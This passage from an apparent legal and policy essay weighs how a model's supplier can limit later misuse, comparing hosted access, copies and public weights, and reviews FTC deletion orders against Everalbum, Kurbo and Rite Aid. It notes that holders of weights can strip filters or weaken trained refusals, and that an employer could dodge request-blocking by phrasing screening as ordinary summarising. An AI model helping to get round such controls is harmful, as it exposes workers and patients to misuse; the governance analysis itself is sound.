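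| Filters and detectors | Provider controls them | Customer can remove them | Any user can remove them |
| Refusals trained into the model | Customer can weaken them only if the provider permits fine-tuning | Customer can weaken them | Any user can weaken them |
| Stopping further use | Provider closes the account | Provider needs the customer's cooperation or a court order | Nobody can reach every copy |

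Hosting the model gives the first hospital the most control over Move A, but the second hospital would have to send its patients' messages to the first, and that transfer needs its own justification under data protection law. Giving the second hospital a copy avoids the transfer. If the second hospital is a public body with its own regulator and a reputation to protect, a copy with a strict contract may be better.

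Hosting wouldn't reliably stop Move C either. An employer could ask a hosted general-purpose model to summarise the mood of each worker's emails, which looks like ordinary office work, and then use the summaries to decide promotions. The provider would see the emails and the summaries but not the decisions. It could block requests that openly ask for a diagnosis, but that would catch only careless employers. An inspector would have to examine how employers make their decisions to catch the others.

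For public weights, the effective controls come before publication. The hospital can decline to publish, or release only a version with less sensitive abilities. After publication, it can ask websites to take down copies that breach the licence, which makes them harder to find but doesn't affect those already downloaded. This is one reason Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a legal duty that applies when one party transfers a model to another.

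### Remedies after a breach

Ending a contract or closing an account stops future use of a hosted model, but the customer may keep what it has already gained. Damages can compensate the supplier, but in Move C the harm falls on the workers, who have no contract with the hospital. Regulators can go further. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data.

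One of these cases, against Everalbum, closely resembles a breach of purpose limitation. The company's app, Ever, stored people's photographs, and Everalbum used some of them to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

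In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. If it had only had to delete the data, it would have kept much of the data's value in those algorithms. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, the settlement required the company to pay more than $1.5 billion and erase the pirated data, as Wang and colleagues mention, but not to delete any models.

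These orders enforced promises to consumers and a law on children's privacy, not a general rule that models must be used only for their original purpose. If Everalbum had told its users plainly from the start that it would train facial recognition on their photographs, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The orders also concerned data that a company had obtained or kept improperly, so they are a poor precedent for Move C if the hospital trained its model lawfully and only the employer's use was wrong.

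The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more useful for that situation, because it concerned how the company used a system. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company failed to test the system's accuracy before deploying it. A 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

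A deletion order works best while there are few copies and the regulator knows who holds them. It is hard to decide what should happen to any models that others have made from the deleted one. Deletion also costs some companies far more than others. The hospital could rebuild its sorting tool in a few days if it still had the messages, but the developer of a general-purpose model might lose an investment of many millions of dollars because of a small part of its training data. A regulator may reasonably hesitate to order that, and might instead require filters or ban particular uses.

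Deletion can also destroy evidence. A worker who lost a promotion in Move C would need the model's output to show that the model had affected the decision. The regulator should therefore have the employer stop using the model at once. Before deleting anything, the employer should preserve the records securely, tell the workers the model screened, and reconsider the decisions made about them.
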